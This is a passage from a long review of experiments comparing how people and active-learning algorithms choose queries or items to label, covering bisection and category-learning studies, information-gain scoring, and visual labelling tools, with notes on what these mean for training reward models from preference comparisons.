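At low noise the comparison fails for the opposite reason, because no participant could have matched the bound's constant. A rate of 0.347 over 45 queries would reduce the error by a factor of about six million, to less than a millionth of the scale. But the eggs varied in steps of 0.003, and people could not see differences much below 0.06.

The paper again gives the numbers but not the calculation. Suppose a participant starts with an average error of 0.22 and eventually gets as close to the boundary as her eyesight allows. Her remaining error might equal the just noticeable difference, 0.06, or average about 0.03 if her guesses are spread evenly over the range of eggs she cannot tell from the true boundary. Over 45 queries, a decline from 0.22 to 0.06 gives an average decay constant of 0.029, and a decline to 0.03 gives 0.044. The four human constants for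 noise levels up to 0.2 are between 0.030 and 0.042, within this range.

They may therefore depend as much on the eggs and the length of the session as on how well people search. A participant who bisected perfectly would do no better on this measure and might do worse. She would reach the limit of her eyesight by about her first guess, where the fitted line starts, so her decay constant would be close to zero. This limit might also explain why the human constant was lower at zero noise than at 0.05, but so could random variation.

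The shape of the curve is the main evidence on the other side. If participants had reached their limit early, the logarithm of their error would have dropped steeply and then levelled off, but Castro and colleagues found that it fell steadily. At zero noise, a final error of 0.03 and a fitted decline by a factor of 3.7 imply an error of about 0.11 at the first guess. Exact bisection guarantees an error of at most 0.0625 by then. A larger final error would imply a larger first error. On this evidence, participants did search more slowly than bisection, and eyesight is only part of the explanation.

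Averaging weakens the point somewhat, because if each of 14 people finds the boundary suddenly but at a different moment, their average error falls gradually and may look like a straight line. The paper plots each participant's guesses separately, and at least one person's guesses shifted back and forth considerably within a session. Castro and colleagues kept such cases in the analysis because everyone did relatively well at some noise level and had evidently taken the task seriously.

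Of the five noise levels, 0.2 allows the least unfair comparison. At the bound's rate, the error there would fall from 0.22 to 0.02 by the end of the session, which is finer than people can see, but not by an extreme margin. People's decay constant was 0.030, a little over half the bound's 0.053. This shortfall is much smaller than the elevenfold one at zero noise, and is probably a better guide to how well people searched.

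### Copying the computer

At low noise, participants given machine-selected queries did about as well as those who chose their own, and at high noise they did substantially better. At first sight, the algorithm appears to have taught them where the boundary was.

Castro and colleagues found that nearly all of these participants had used a shortcut. Once the participants noticed that the computer's eggs soon settled near one place, they submitted the latest egg, or one very like it, as their guess. The shortcut works because probabilistic bisection always queries its best estimate. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence*, which analyses Horstein's original method, proves that the queries move back and forth across the true value while getting steadily closer to it. A participant could copy the last query without knowing which animals had hatched.

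Castro and colleagues doubted that these people had learned the boundary at all, and thought they had more likely learned to trust the computer. They therefore call the result inconclusive on their question of whether machine learning can improve human learning.

The copying is less of a problem for preference learning, because a person training a reward model needs the machine to reach the right answer, whether or not the person could have found it alone. Participants passed on the algorithm's estimate almost unchanged, so their errors roughly measure how well the algorithm did with its own queries, though they also include people's imprecision in reproducing a shape.

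At high noise, the algorithm located the boundary better than the people who chose for themselves, so the answers contained more information than those people extracted. This is direct evidence that human search was not optimal at 0.4, although it comes from six participants.

At low noise, the algorithm's estimate should have been very accurate by the end of a session. At a noise level of 0.1, for example, the bound on its average error is 0.013. Yet participants who copied that estimate were no closer to the boundary than participants who had searched for the boundary themselves. The simplest explanation is that both groups were by then about as accurate as their eyes and memories allowed. That explanation fits badly with the steady decline in the logarithm of error, and the published results do not resolve the conflict. They do suggest that with reliable answers, one dimension and 45 queries,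 people who chose their own queries ended up about as close to the boundary as they would have with the algorithm's help.

### Sample size and task

Each participant had one session at each noise level, so each average covers six boundaries in the machine-selected condition and 14 for the choosers. The random draw of boundaries affected these averages even before any egg hatched, because a boundary near the middle of the scale is easy to guess. With six randomly drawn boundaries, the average error from always submitting the middle shape has a standard error of about 0.05, nearly a quarter of its expected value of 0.22. With 14 boundaries, the standard error is still 0.03.

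This may explain an odd result in the random group. Its improvement was indistinguishable from zero at noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 but, by implication, not at 0.4, where the answers contained far less information. The theory of passive learning does not predict this pattern, and in a group of 13 it is most likely an accident. The finding that choosing helps at low noise is more secure, since the lead lasted through the session. The exact size of any decay constant is much less certain.

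Castro and colleagues also counted queries, not minutes. Scrolling to an egg presumably takes longer than watching one appear, so the choosers' lead per minute was probably smaller than their lead per query and may have disappeared at moderate noise.

The task gave people a good chance to choose useful queries. The eggs varied along a single dimension, participants knew this, and they could produce any egg on the scale, so they could always ask about a midpoint. With many features, a person would first have to work out which ones mattered and which direction to search in. The experimenters concede that the task is not especially natural.

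They also made every answer equally noisy, however close the egg was to the boundary. In a footnote they explain that the theoretical gap between active and passive learning is dramatic in this case, and that noise which decreases away from the boundary may be more natural. Preference comparisons have this second kind of noise. The computer answered students' questions near the boundary as reliably as easy ones, but someone who picks similarly close comparisons to train a reward model has to judge the near-ties herself.

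## Laboratory experiments: which queries people choose, and why choice sometimes fails to help

The alien-egg experiment measured how fast people's guesses improved, but not how good their individual queries were. Other psychologists have compared each query with the alternatives the person could have picked at that moment, and varied the structure of what people had to learn.

### Scoring a question in bits

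The usual score for a question is its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce the questioner's uncertainty. Uncertainty here means entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all the hypotheses she considers. Two equally likely hypotheses give 1 bit, and a single certain one gives 0. The expected gain from a question is

H(before) − Σ P(answer) · H(after that answer).

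Suppose someone learns that 60, 80, 10 and 30 all follow a hidden rule. She gives "multiples of 10" a probability of 94% and "multiples of 5" a probability of 6%, so her uncertainty is 0.33 bits. If she asks whether 15 follows the rule, either answer tells her which rule is correct and so gains her all 0.33 bits. Asking about 50 gains her nothing, because 50 fits both rules.

This example comes from Nelson and Movellan's *Active inference in concept learning*. In their experiment, 29 students saw one or more numbers that followed a rule, tested one more number between 1 and 100, and then guessed the rule. Nelson and Movellan took the probabilities from an existing model of which number rules people find plausible. They compared the students' questions with three simulated strategies: asking the most informative question, asking about the number most likely to follow the rule (confirming),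 and asking at random. The table gives the average gain in bits over nine trials.

| Examples shown | Students | Most informative | Confirming | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single number | 0.70–0.73 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.35–0.54 |
| Several numbers, one rule almost certain | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 |
| Four numbers from an interval, such as 16, 23, 19, 20 | 0.31–0.47 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14–0.20 |

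The students did well after a single example. Shown only the number 16, eight of the 29 asked about 4, the best possible question. The number 4 fits powers of 4, powers of 2 and square numbers, but the model gave these three rules a combined probability of only 51%, so even the question most likely to get a "yes" was almost as likely to get a "no". Confirming questions were therefore also informative in these trials, and we cannot tell from the results which kind the students were trying to ask.

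The two kinds differ in the other trials. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, 17 students tested another multiple of 10 and only five tested an odd multiple of 5. The 17 missed only about a quarter of a bit of information on average, because there was little left to learn. There was more to learn in the interval trials, where students still had to find where the interval ended. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, about half the students sensibly tested a number just outside that range. But in each interval trial about a third tested a number inside the range, which gives no information if the rule is an interval.

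Nelson and Movellan doubted that these students were being foolish. In an earlier task, 81 people had rated how likely various numbers were to follow a rule, and they were less certain than the model that every number inside the range belonged. A question about 18 is informative to someone who suspects the rule has gaps, so the score of zero may reflect an error in the model. Scoring a question this way requires knowing what the questioner believes.

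### Searching with the answers in view

In *Active Learning Strategies in a Spatial Concept Learning Game*, Gureckis and Markant (2009) avoided much of that problem by telling people exactly what was possible. In their game, which resembles Battleship, three rectangles were hidden on a 10 × 10 grid in one of 563,559,150 equally likely arrangements. Players turned over one square at a time, with a penalty of one point for each square and two for each mistake in drawing the rectangles at the end. The researchers scored each choice by how many points an ideal learner who had seen the same squares would expect to save by making it.

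Six students played, and the analysis covers 20 games from each. They turned over an average of 34.4 squares per game, of which only 1.8 could not have taught them anything new. Gureckis and Markant judged the students' choices generally effective. The students chose more slowly and more efficiently when working out the edges of a rectangle they had already hit than when looking for a new one.

Six people are a small sample, but the contrast with the egg experiment is suggestive. Uncovered squares and a reminder of the possible rectangles stayed visible until players made the final drawing from memory, so nobody had to remember earlier answers when choosing the next square. An interface for comparing robot clips could offer the same help.

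### One dimension or two

In *Category Learning Through Active Sampling*, Markant and Gureckis (2010) asked 180 students to learn which of two television channels an antenna received. The antennas were circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line through the middle. For half the students, the channel depended on only one of these features, so the task was to find a threshold, as with the eggs. For the other half, it depended on both, so the boundary between the channels was a diagonal line. This second task is more like preference learning, because a reward that trades speed against safety also has a diagonal boundary. The answers were also less reliable near the boundary, as they are when people compare two nearly equal options.

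In both tasks, students who designed their own antennas classified new ones more accurately than students who saw random examples. But with the diagonal boundary, the choosers averaged only 75% correct. Their queries were reliably closer to the boundary than random ones only from around the sixth of eight rounds, compared with the second round in the simpler task. Markant and Gureckis attribute the difficulty to a strong prior belief in one-feature rules. Someone who thinks only size matters will query around some critical size, and most of those antennas lie far from a diagonal boundary.

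The evidence is less clear that the shape of the category changes how much people gain from choosing. Markant and Gureckis found that the advantage did not differ significantly between the two tasks, although it shrank during training with the diagonal boundary. They then ran a larger version, reported in *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014). Dohnke and Russwinkel, who reanalysed part of the data in *Modeling Active and Passive Hypothesis Testing in Category Learning with ACT-R* (2026), report that choosers did better than the random group when one feature defined the category and about as well when two did. MacDonald and Frank repeated the experiment online in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?* (2016) and found an advantage for choosers in both tasks.

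| Experiment | Participants | Boundary on one feature | Diagonal boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markant and Gureckis, 2010 | 180 | Choosers better | Choosers better, mostly early on |
| Markant and Gureckis, 2014 | 240 | Choosers better | About equal |
| MacDonald and Frank, two-round version | 196 | Choosers better | Choosers better, by less |

The disagreement may be due to chance. MacDonald and Frank put the original advantage with one feature at 0.47 standard deviations. With 30 people per group, as in the first two experiments, a true effect of that size would reach significance less than half the time. The difference they found between the two tasks was not statistically reliable either. The safest reading is that choosing helps with simple boundaries and probably helps somewhat with diagonal ones, where people still learn much less.

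In a further experiment, MacDonald and Frank gave people one round of random examples and one round of examples they chose themselves, in either order. Those who started with random examples improved more and later chose better queries. They had also had a full round of practice before choosing, so the benefit may come from practice of any kind. In either case, people, like machines, seem to choose poorly at first, so someone training a reward model may choose better queries after answering some random ones.

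### The same queries in other hands

The antenna experiments also had a yoked condition, in which each participant watched the queries that a chooser had made. Yoked participants are usually compared with the choosers, who had the same data, but they can also be compared with the random group. The yoked and random groups both only watched, so a difference between them reflects the quality of the data.

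In the 2010 experiment, yoked participants were less accurate than choosers in both tasks and no more accurate than the random group, so the choosers' queries had no detectable advantage over random ones for anyone else. Choosers who queried closer to the boundary learned better, with correlations between distance and accuracy of −0.42 for one feature and −0.80 for two. Yoked participants showed no such pattern. With one feature, their correlation was positive (0.36), though just short of significance, and some who received the best data were among the worst learners. MacDonald and Frank also found that yoked participants did worse than choosers.

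Markant and Gureckis attribute the gap to people choosing queries that test their own current hypothesis. If one student thinks the boundary is at a certain size, an antenna slightly larger than that is a good test for her, but a student who is focused on the angle learns little from it. In the 2010 data, the queries did lie closer to the choosers' supposed boundaries than to those of the yoked participants. Attention may still explain part of the gap, since choosers could study an antenna for as long as they liked, while yoked participants saw it for a quarter of a second before the answer appeared.

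A reward model is like the yoked participant because it learns from comparisons that someone else picked. It has a better memory than the students, but a trainer who picks comparisons to test her own idea of the task may still choose ones that the model would already get right.

### Two possibilities at a time

When a query has only two possible answers, it is hard to tell what kind of uncertainty attracts people. In *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) therefore had 60 students design antennas with three possible channels and rate how likely each channel was before seeing the answer.

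The ratings can substitute for information gain when each hypothesis predicts a definite answer. Suppose N equally likely hypotheses remain and Nᵢ of them predict answer i. That answer has probability Nᵢ/N and reduces uncertainty by log₂(N/Nᵢ) bits. The expected reduction is the entropy of the answer, so the best query is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. A query yields 1.58 bits on average if all three channels are equally likely, compared with 1 bit if two are equally likely and the third is impossible.

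An ideal learner would choose the first kind of antenna, which has high global uncertainty, but most students behaved differently. Of the 57 students the researchers could analyse, 32 were best described by a rule based only on the two most likely channels, ignoring the third. Seventeen followed global uncertainty, and eight preferred antennas they could already classify. *Where to look next?* (2007) reports a similar pattern in eye movements. Closer analysis suggested that people learning a shape looked wherever local uncertainty was greatest, although they had at first seemed to maximise total information.

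The local strategy apparently did the students no harm. Of the 32 who followed it, 23 learned the rule, compared with nine of the 17 who followed global uncertainty. Markant and colleagues suggest that an answer is easier to use when it decides between two possibilities. The causation could also run the other way, because a student who has learned most of the rule can rule out one channel for most antennas, which makes her uncertainty look local. The statistical link between local queries and success was also weak, and it lost significance when the researchers applied a stricter test for careless ratings.

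The distinction does not matter for a single pair of options, because both measures rank all queries with two possible answers in the same order. People also often simplify a problem by varying one feature and holding the others constant, which could matter more. Comparing two routes that differ only in speed can confirm that the trainer likes speed, but it doesn't show how much safety she would give up for it.

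### Conflicting answers near the boundary

In most of these experiments, people moved their queries towards the boundary. In *Schrödinger's Category*, Patterson and Karuza tested whether people still do this when the labels near the boundary are ambiguous. They surrounded a category with a fuzzy zone in which two "teachers" gave conflicting labels. Compared with people who had a sharp boundary, people who had the fuzzy zone avoided the uncertain area and sampled densely from the part of the category they were already sure about. They later classified new items less accurately, even outside the fuzzy zone.

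Avoiding the zone was not necessarily a mistake. *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning* (Markant and Gureckis, 2014) gives the example of someone who believes a coin is fair. She cannot predict the next flip, but neither result would change her belief much. An unpredictable answer is informative only if the uncertainty comes from not knowing which hypothesis is true, rather than from noise. In the noisiest egg sessions, for example, the answer to an evenly splitting query was completely unpredictable but gave only 0.029 bits of information about the boundary.

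People can therefore keep asking about cases too noisy to learn from, as the title of Markant and Gureckis's paper suggests, or stay too far from them, as Patterson and Karuza's participants did. The useful queries in the fuzzy category were probably those just outside the noisy zone, where answers were reliable and still helped to locate the edge. A near-tie between two robot clips raises the same problem, except that the conflict is within the trainer's own judgment.

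### One hypothesis and a short memory

If people hold only one hypothesis at a time, they cannot look for the query that best distinguishes between several. Bonawitz and colleagues (2014) describe a learner who keeps a single hypothesis while the data fit it and otherwise draws a new one. They report that adults and preschoolers behave consistently with this rule.

Dohnke and Russwinkel built a simulated learner that stores one rule about one feature and a confidence value for that rule, but no past examples. It queries near its current threshold. A correct prediction raises its confidence slightly, while a wrong one lowers it and moves the threshold. When its confidence drops below zero, the learner swaps the two channels or switches to the other feature. In the one-feature task, this simple procedure came within 2.5 percentage points of the human choosers' accuracy, averaged over the test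 rounds.

Dohnke and Russwinkel tuned the model's settings to the same human data, which makes the fit less impressive. The model learned better from random examples than from its own queries, whereas people learned better from queries they chose. The model therefore shows that one hypothesis is enough to learn at human speed, but it doesn't explain why choosing helped people. With the diagonal boundary, it scored 14.5 points below people who chose their own queries, because it could not represent that kind of rule.

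Poor memory has similar effects. Markant and Gureckis's 2014 model stores the last eight examples and compares its current hypothesis with one alternative at a time. Dohnke and Russwinkel report that it reproduces the human results closely. Because the model limits both memory and the number of hypotheses, this match cannot show which limit affects people more. The difference matters in practice because a computer can easily store old answers for a trainer, but supplying hypotheses she has not thought of is harder.

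People who choose their own queries can also fail to discover that their hypothesis is wrong. Braunlich and Love (2021), in *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, model a learner who finds one feature useful, keeps sampling it and never learns that another feature matters too. On their account, choosing one's own data helps when one's hypotheses are close to the truth but can do harm otherwise. *How do instructions, examples, and testing shape task representations?* (2023) offers some evidence for a remedy. Participants trying to discover the hidden rule behind a simple physical system benefited from more chances to notice that they had misunderstood the task.

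### Confirming queries and the case for them

Peter Wason's selection task, which asks people to test an "if p then q" rule, did much to give people a reputation for seeking confirmation. In the version described by Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999), four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number. Only the A and the 7 can prove the rule false. In early experiments, 4% of people chose exactly these two cards, while 46% chose the A and the 2.

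Oaksford and Chater replied in 1994 that people treat the task as gathering evidence about the world, where the things a rule mentions are usually rare. Take the rule "everyone who ate the oysters fell ill", and suppose that 10% of guests ate oysters, 20% fell ill, and the rule is initially as likely as the alternative that oysters and illness are unrelated. The expected information gain is then 0.61 bits from asking an oyster eater whether she fell ill, 0.15 from asking an ill guest what she ate, and 0.05 from asking a healthy one. Most healthy guests avoided the oysters whether or not the rule is true, so asking them reveals little. If 70% ate oysters and 80% fell ill, asking a healthy guest is more informative than asking an ill one, at 0.49 bits versus 0.03.

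On this account, choosing the 2 is a sensible habit that looks wrong because the experimenter has misdescribed what people are doing. The argument is persuasive for open-ended rules but less so for four cards on a table, where rarity has no bearing on which cards can refute the rule. Khemlani (2018) summarises a rival account in *50 years of the selection task*. Drawing on 228 experiments, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird argue that people intuitively pick cards that match the rule and look for counterexamples only when they deliberate.

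The rarity defence is also weak for pairwise comparisons, because neither answer is inherently rare. Swapping the two options reverses the answer. A trainer who picks pairs with an obvious winner will usually get the answer that she and the model both predicted.

In *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, Chari and Pattanaik (2026) defend confirming queries on other grounds. They simulated a learner that asks about numbers between 0 and 100 and uses a large language model to propose rules that fit the answers. On four easy rules, such as "odd numbers", the learner needed 3 to 8 queries when it maximised information gain and 2 to 6 when it asked about numbers it expected to fit the rule. The informative queries eliminated many rules at once, and the language model often proposed poor replacements. Chari and Pattanaik suggest that people may seek confirmation for a similar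 reason, to avoid inventing new hypotheses from scratch.

Their results support the warning about information gain better than the defence of confirmation. Confirming queries did not beat random ones on any of the 12 rules tested, and did worse on several. For "multiples of 3 or 7", maximising information gain took 8 queries and random choice took 13, while the confirming learner had not found the rule after 50. None of the strategies found "one less than a prime" or "twice a square minus 2" within that limit, probably because the language model rarely proposed such rules.

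## User studies: people and algorithms choosing which items to label or rate

Researchers who build data-labelling tools have also tested how well people choose items, but in their studies, unlike in the laboratory experiments, the learner is a machine. A person or an algorithm picks items from a large collection, and a classifier (a program that sorts items into classes) trains on the labelled items. The better chooser, person or algorithm, is the one whose classifier makes fewer mistakes after the same number of labels.

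Each query in these studies is about a single item. A label puts that item in a class, while a comparison only ranks two options, so the results apply to preference learning only by analogy. They can still show whether people notice which data a machine lacks.

### Sixteen people and sixteen algorithms

Bernard, Hutter and colleagues, in *Comparing Visual-Interactive Labeling with Active Learning*, compared 16 people with 16 active learning algorithms on images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. The easy task had two classes (0 and 1), the medium task had five and the hard task had all ten, with 100 images per class. The participants had a background in visualisation, data mining or machine learning, but none had worked closely with these images.

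Participants chose images without seeing them, so they could not look for an especially instructive digit, such as a 7 that might pass for a 1. The t-SNE algorithm had placed every image on a flat map, with similar images close together, and each unlabelled image appeared as a small cross. Clicking a cross revealed the image and recorded its true label. Participants knew which digits the collection contained, and they could see where the crosses formed clusters and which clusters already had labels. Three of the four versions of the map also showed the classifiers' current predictions by colouring or outlining the classes.

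All 16 algorithms used the current classifiers' predictions to choose images. Some picked the image whose two most likely classes were closest in probability. Others picked the image on which three classifiers disagreed most, much as Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of robot clips by ensemble disagreement.

Bernard and colleagues added two benchmarks: random selection, repeated 50 times, and a greedy search with access to all the labels. At each step, the greedy search tried every remaining image and kept the one that improved accuracy most. No real method can do this, because the labels aren't available in advance.

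On the easy task, the classifiers reached an average accuracy of 0.96 after 20 labels when people chose the items and 0.85 when algorithms did. On the hard task, they reached 0.42 and 0.35, respectively. The 95% confidence intervals were far apart on the easy task but just touched on the hard one, at 0.38. On the medium task, people led slightly at first. Later the algorithms caught up with people using the best version of the map, at 0.85, and overtook those using the version without predictions, who reached 0.82.

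The greedy search reached 0.70 accuracy on the hard task after 20 labels, so people were much closer to the algorithms than to this benchmark. The gap probably overstates how much better anyone could do, since the search seems to have picked images by their effect on the same test used to measure its accuracy. *Learning from the Best* (Bernard, Hutter and colleagues, 2018), a short paper about this search, calls it "quasi-optimal". On the easy task, some participants briefly matched the search.

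Results varied more between people than between algorithms on the medium and hard tasks. Bernard and colleagues concluded that human control helps on average but that some individuals do worse with it, which matters to anyone who relies on a single annotator. The algorithms' average is also an imperfect baseline, because an engineer would run one good algorithm, and the best of the 16 must have done better than the average of 0.35.

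Practice may also have helped the participants, because everyone used the four versions of the map in the same order and the images came from the same random draw each time. But practice cannot explain the whole result, because people beat the algorithms on the easy task with every version, including the first, and on the hard task the first version performed best at the start.

### The cold start

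An algorithm that selects the cases its model is most uncertain about needs a model that can estimate uncertainty well. Until the model has enough labels to do that, a period called the cold start, the algorithm's choices can be worse than random ones.

If two classes are equally common and the first three images to be labeled are chosen at random, all three images will show the same digit one time in four. A classifier trained on them has no information about the other digit and will predict the same one everywhere. With ten classes, random selection takes about 29 labels on average to find at least one example of each, and the first 20 labels cover about nine classes. A person who sees ten separate clusters and clicks once in each can find all ten digits with ten labels. On the easy task, accuracy was often around 0.95 after three labels.

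Bernard and colleagues attribute people's early lead to the algorithms' poor early performance. The algorithms at first did worse than random selection, and in a longer run of 150 labels they overtook it at about the 50th. The study compared people with algorithms on the hard task over only the first 50 labels, when these algorithms are weakest, so it does not show which would have been ahead after 150.

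Bernard and colleagues also found that people can outperform active learning, provided the map separates the classes well. The program that draws the map places images by similarity, without using class labels, so its clusters match the digits only if images of the same digit look more alike than images of different digits. With all ten digits, the classes overlapped more and people's lead over the algorithms was smaller.

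Algorithms can use clusters too. Bernard and colleagues mention that choosing items from dense regions is a promising way to start when there are no labels, but none of their 16 algorithms did this. The participants therefore beat algorithms that did not use the most useful information on the screen. A fairer comparison would have given the algorithms the same map, or the data behind it.

Reward models also have a cold start, because before the first answers, the models in an ensemble differ only in their random starting values, and their disagreement doesn't reflect what the trainer wants. Clusters of similar options could help a person choose varied comparisons at this stage. But preference learning has no fixed list of classes to cover, and two robot movements that look alike may deserve very different scores.

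### What happens against the clock

The first part of the experiment counted labels and ignored the time it took to choose them. In the second part, the same participants labeled the digits themselves, with five minutes for each of four conditions. An algorithm suggested images in two conditions, and the participants found them on the map in the other two. For each method, one condition allowed a single label at a time and the other allowed several.

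The classifiers were about equally accurate in all four conditions at first, but for the rest of the five minutes they were more accurate when the algorithm chose the images. Participants who picked single images from the map also labelled fewer images, since they had to explore the map before each choice.

Labelling images in groups was much faster. Participants could draw a loop around a cluster, remove the images that didn't belong and label the rest at once, sometimes 50 or more. They labelled about 450 images in five minutes on average, and the slowest participant labelled more than the fastest in any other condition. But accuracy was lower than with active learning. Many participants labelled no examples of some digits, and dozens of similar images from one cluster add little to what the first few provide. Kompatscher and colleagues similarly found that grouping robot clips gave more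 preferences but less information per preference.

The instructions partly explain the poor result, because they asked participants for as many labels as possible and did not mention covering all the digits. A participant who spent her five minutes on three large clusters was following the instructions.

The time spent choosing items matters less when each judgment takes longer. If a person needs four seconds to find a good item and one second to label it, as she might with a digit, she gives a fifth as many labels in the same time as she would if the items were chosen for her. If each judgment takes a minute, she loses about 6% of her labels, and a modest improvement in their quality makes up for that. The digit experiment was therefore a hard test for human choice in this respect.

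### People's strategies without the people

Bernard and colleagues asked participants to think aloud and identified ten strategies from what they said and did. Six relied on the layout of the data. Participants started with dense areas or the centres of clusters, spread their labels evenly over the map, picked outliers or items at the edges of clusters, or looked for ideal examples of a class. The other four relied on the classifiers' predictions. For instance, participants labelled items where the outlines of two predicted classes overlapped, or items that stretched an outline far from its centre. They used these four strategies more when the map displayed the predictions.

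In a follow-up, *Towards User-Centered Active Learning Algorithms* (Bernard, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, 2018), the researchers turned all ten strategies into programs. Spreading labels evenly, for example, becomes a simple rule. For each unlabelled item x, find its distance to the nearest labelled item t, then choose the item for which this distance is greatest:

next item = argmax over x of (min over t of d(x, t)).

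The program for "dense areas first" gives equal weight to this rule and to a measure of how crowded the area around the item is. "Class borders" looks for places where the classifier predicts different classes for neighbouring items.

The researchers compared the programs with active learning algorithms, random selection and the greedy search on four data sets. Strategies based on clusters and dense areas worked well early on and considerably reduced the cold-start problem. Strategies based on the separation between predicted classes did better later, and some had the potential to outperform existing active learning algorithms. A person or algorithm choosing items should therefore cover the data first, then refine the class boundaries as labels accumulate.

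These results weaken the case for human selection in one way, since a program can follow the same strategies without taking up anyone's time. Choosing ideal examples of a class is harder to automate, because the program needed someone to supply a typical example of each class first. People's lasting advantage is probably this kind of knowledge, which the unlabelled data do not contain.

In an earlier study, *User-based active learning*, Seifert and Granitzer (2010) proposed letting users pick items from a display of the classifier's output probabilities. They simulated several ways of picking, and these outperformed uncertainty sampling and were more robust across data sets. They point out that a user who sees one item at a time can hardly judge whether it is an outlier. A display of the whole collection solves that problem, but a simulated user reads it perfectly and never tires, so a study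 with real users is a stronger test.

### Three other ways to see the data

In *Interactive visual labelling versus active learning*, Chegini, Bernard and colleagues (2020) ran such a study with nine people who knew machine learning. One of their two test collections had 200 images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. The other had 192 countries, described by ten World Bank statistics such as life expectancy and access to electricity. The classifier had to sort the countries into four income groups.

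Each participant chose 30 items from each collection with each of three displays. One was a map like the one in the digit experiment. Another was a grid with a scatterplot for every pair of attributes. The third drew each item as a line across a row of vertical axes, one per attribute. As before, the program supplied the correct label for each item.

With all three displays, classifiers trained on the items participants chose were more accurate than those trained on items chosen by active learning. Chegini and colleagues averaged the results of three uncertainty-based algorithms for the active learning figure. Participants liked the map best. Their strategies depended on the display, and some chose items near the centre of whatever they were looking at.

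The study improves on the digit experiment because it varied the order of the displays between participants. The country data also allowed people to use their general knowledge of rich and poor countries when looking at a plot of life expectancy against male employment, whereas positions on the digit map showed only similarity.

Participants also had no time limit, so the result concerns accuracy per label. Each participant labelled the same collection three times in a row and may have remembered parts of it. Thirty labels is again a small number, and uncertainty-based algorithms tend to do badly with so few. Together, the two studies are good evidence that people with a useful display choose better than uncertainty-based algorithms for the first few dozen labels, but neither provides evidence that people keep their lead after that.

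### How well people teach without training

Participants in the digit experiment did not know an item's class before they clicked on it. A teacher who knows the rule should need far fewer examples. In *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011) calculate how many such a teacher needs for rules that combine several conditions, such as "red and square".

Suppose each object has six yes-or-no features, and r of them determine whether it fits a rule. The teacher can show two objects that fit the rule and differ in every irrelevant feature, so the learner can ignore those features. She then shows r objects that don't fit, each differing from a fitting object in just one relevant feature. This takes r + 2 examples. If all six features are relevant, one fitting object is enough, so she never needs more than seven examples. This maximum is the teaching dimension of such rules.

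For random examples, Cakmak and Thomaz use a standard guarantee from learning theory. To have a 95% chance of an error rate of at most 10%, the learner needs

(1/0.10) × (6 ln 3 + ln(1/0.05)) ≈ 96 examples.

The contrast between 7 and 96 exaggerates the benefit of teaching. Six yes-or-no features allow only 64 objects, so a learner could find the exact rule by asking about each object once. Cakmak and Thomaz put the number of queries an active learner needs between 10 and 64. The high end applies when only one object fits the rule and the learner has to search for it, as with the rare exceptions in Dasgupta's examples.

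*Human Teaching Complexity*, an unsigned draft reproduced with the paper, compares people's examples with optimal or useful teaching sequences on three problems and finds that people do not naturally produce the best examples. In a second experiment, people's examples improved significantly when they received either step-by-step instructions or a general rule of thumb. At least part of their difficulty was therefore not knowing which examples would help the machine learn, and an interface could explain this.

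Cakmak and Thomaz propose mixed-initiative active learning, in which the teacher offers examples and the learner may ask its own questions in between. The learner must therefore decide when to ask as well as what to ask. Sharing the choice could combine the teacher's knowledge of the rule with the machine's exact record of what it has already learned.

### The machine suggests and the person picks

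In several labelling tools, the machine highlights promising items and the person decides which ones to use. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, *VisGIL* (Grimmeisen, Chegini and Theissler, 2023), as turning an active learning algorithm's estimates of each item's usefulness into visual cues that guide the user's choice.

*cVIL* (Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner, 2024) presents a tool for collections in which a map does not separate the classes. For each class, the tool draws a curve showing how certain the classifier is about the items it assigned to that class. Uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the two highest class probabilities, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give an uncertainty of 0.8. The user selects a range of the curve and sees the most uncertain images in it. She can then label them one by one or, if they all look right, label the whole range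 at once.

Sixteen people used both this tool and a map to sort photographs of celebrities, by whether the person wore glasses or by whether their hair was black or grey. All 15 participants in the analysis were more accurate with the new tool. Median accuracy was 98.4% with the tool and 96.05% with the map, so the error rate fell by more than half. Participants also tended to finish sooner with the tool (16 minutes versus 18.5), but this difference was not statistically significant.

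This fits the condition Bernard and colleagues set for human choice. The classes overlap heavily on a map of these photographs, and people did better when the display used the classifier's uncertainty instead. Matt and colleagues estimate that about 100 individual labels with their tool gave the same accuracy as 600 with the map. That estimate is less reliable because participants chose when to stop, and those having trouble may have labelled more.

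People chose the items in both conditions, so the user study cannot show whether they would have beaten an algorithm. Matt and colleagues tested that only in simulations. When the simulated user labelled single images, the tool did about as well as active learning with the same uncertainty measure. When the simulated user labelled whole ranges, the tool clearly beat active learning on the most complex data set and matched it on the celebrity photographs. But this simulated user always stopped a range just before the first wrong image. Matt and colleagues excluded one real participant from the analysis, who had badly damaged the classifier by selecting the wrong class for a range. For the other participants, labelling whole ranges had no noticeable effect on accuracy. *Scalable Class-Centric Visual Interactive Labeling* (2025) extends the tool to collections with more classes, which the first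 version handled poorly.

Holm's master's thesis, *VILOD* (2025), compared mixed selection with an algorithm that worked alone. The task was to find and draw boxes around rhinos, elephants, zebras and buffaloes in photographs. Holm's tool showed a map of the photographs, shaded the regions where the model was uncertain and marked the photographs that an algorithm suggested. He was the only user and tried three strategies, labelling 30 photographs in each of five rounds for each strategy. The "exploration" strategy followed the structure of the map. The "uncertainty" strategy mostly followed the algorithm's suggestions but left out poor-quality photographs. The "balanced" strategy used all the information on the screen.

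The table shows the model's mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that rewards finding the right animals and drawing accurate boxes.

| New labels | Balanced | Exploration | Uncertainty | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| 30 | 0.669 | 0.637 | 0.630 | 0.656 |
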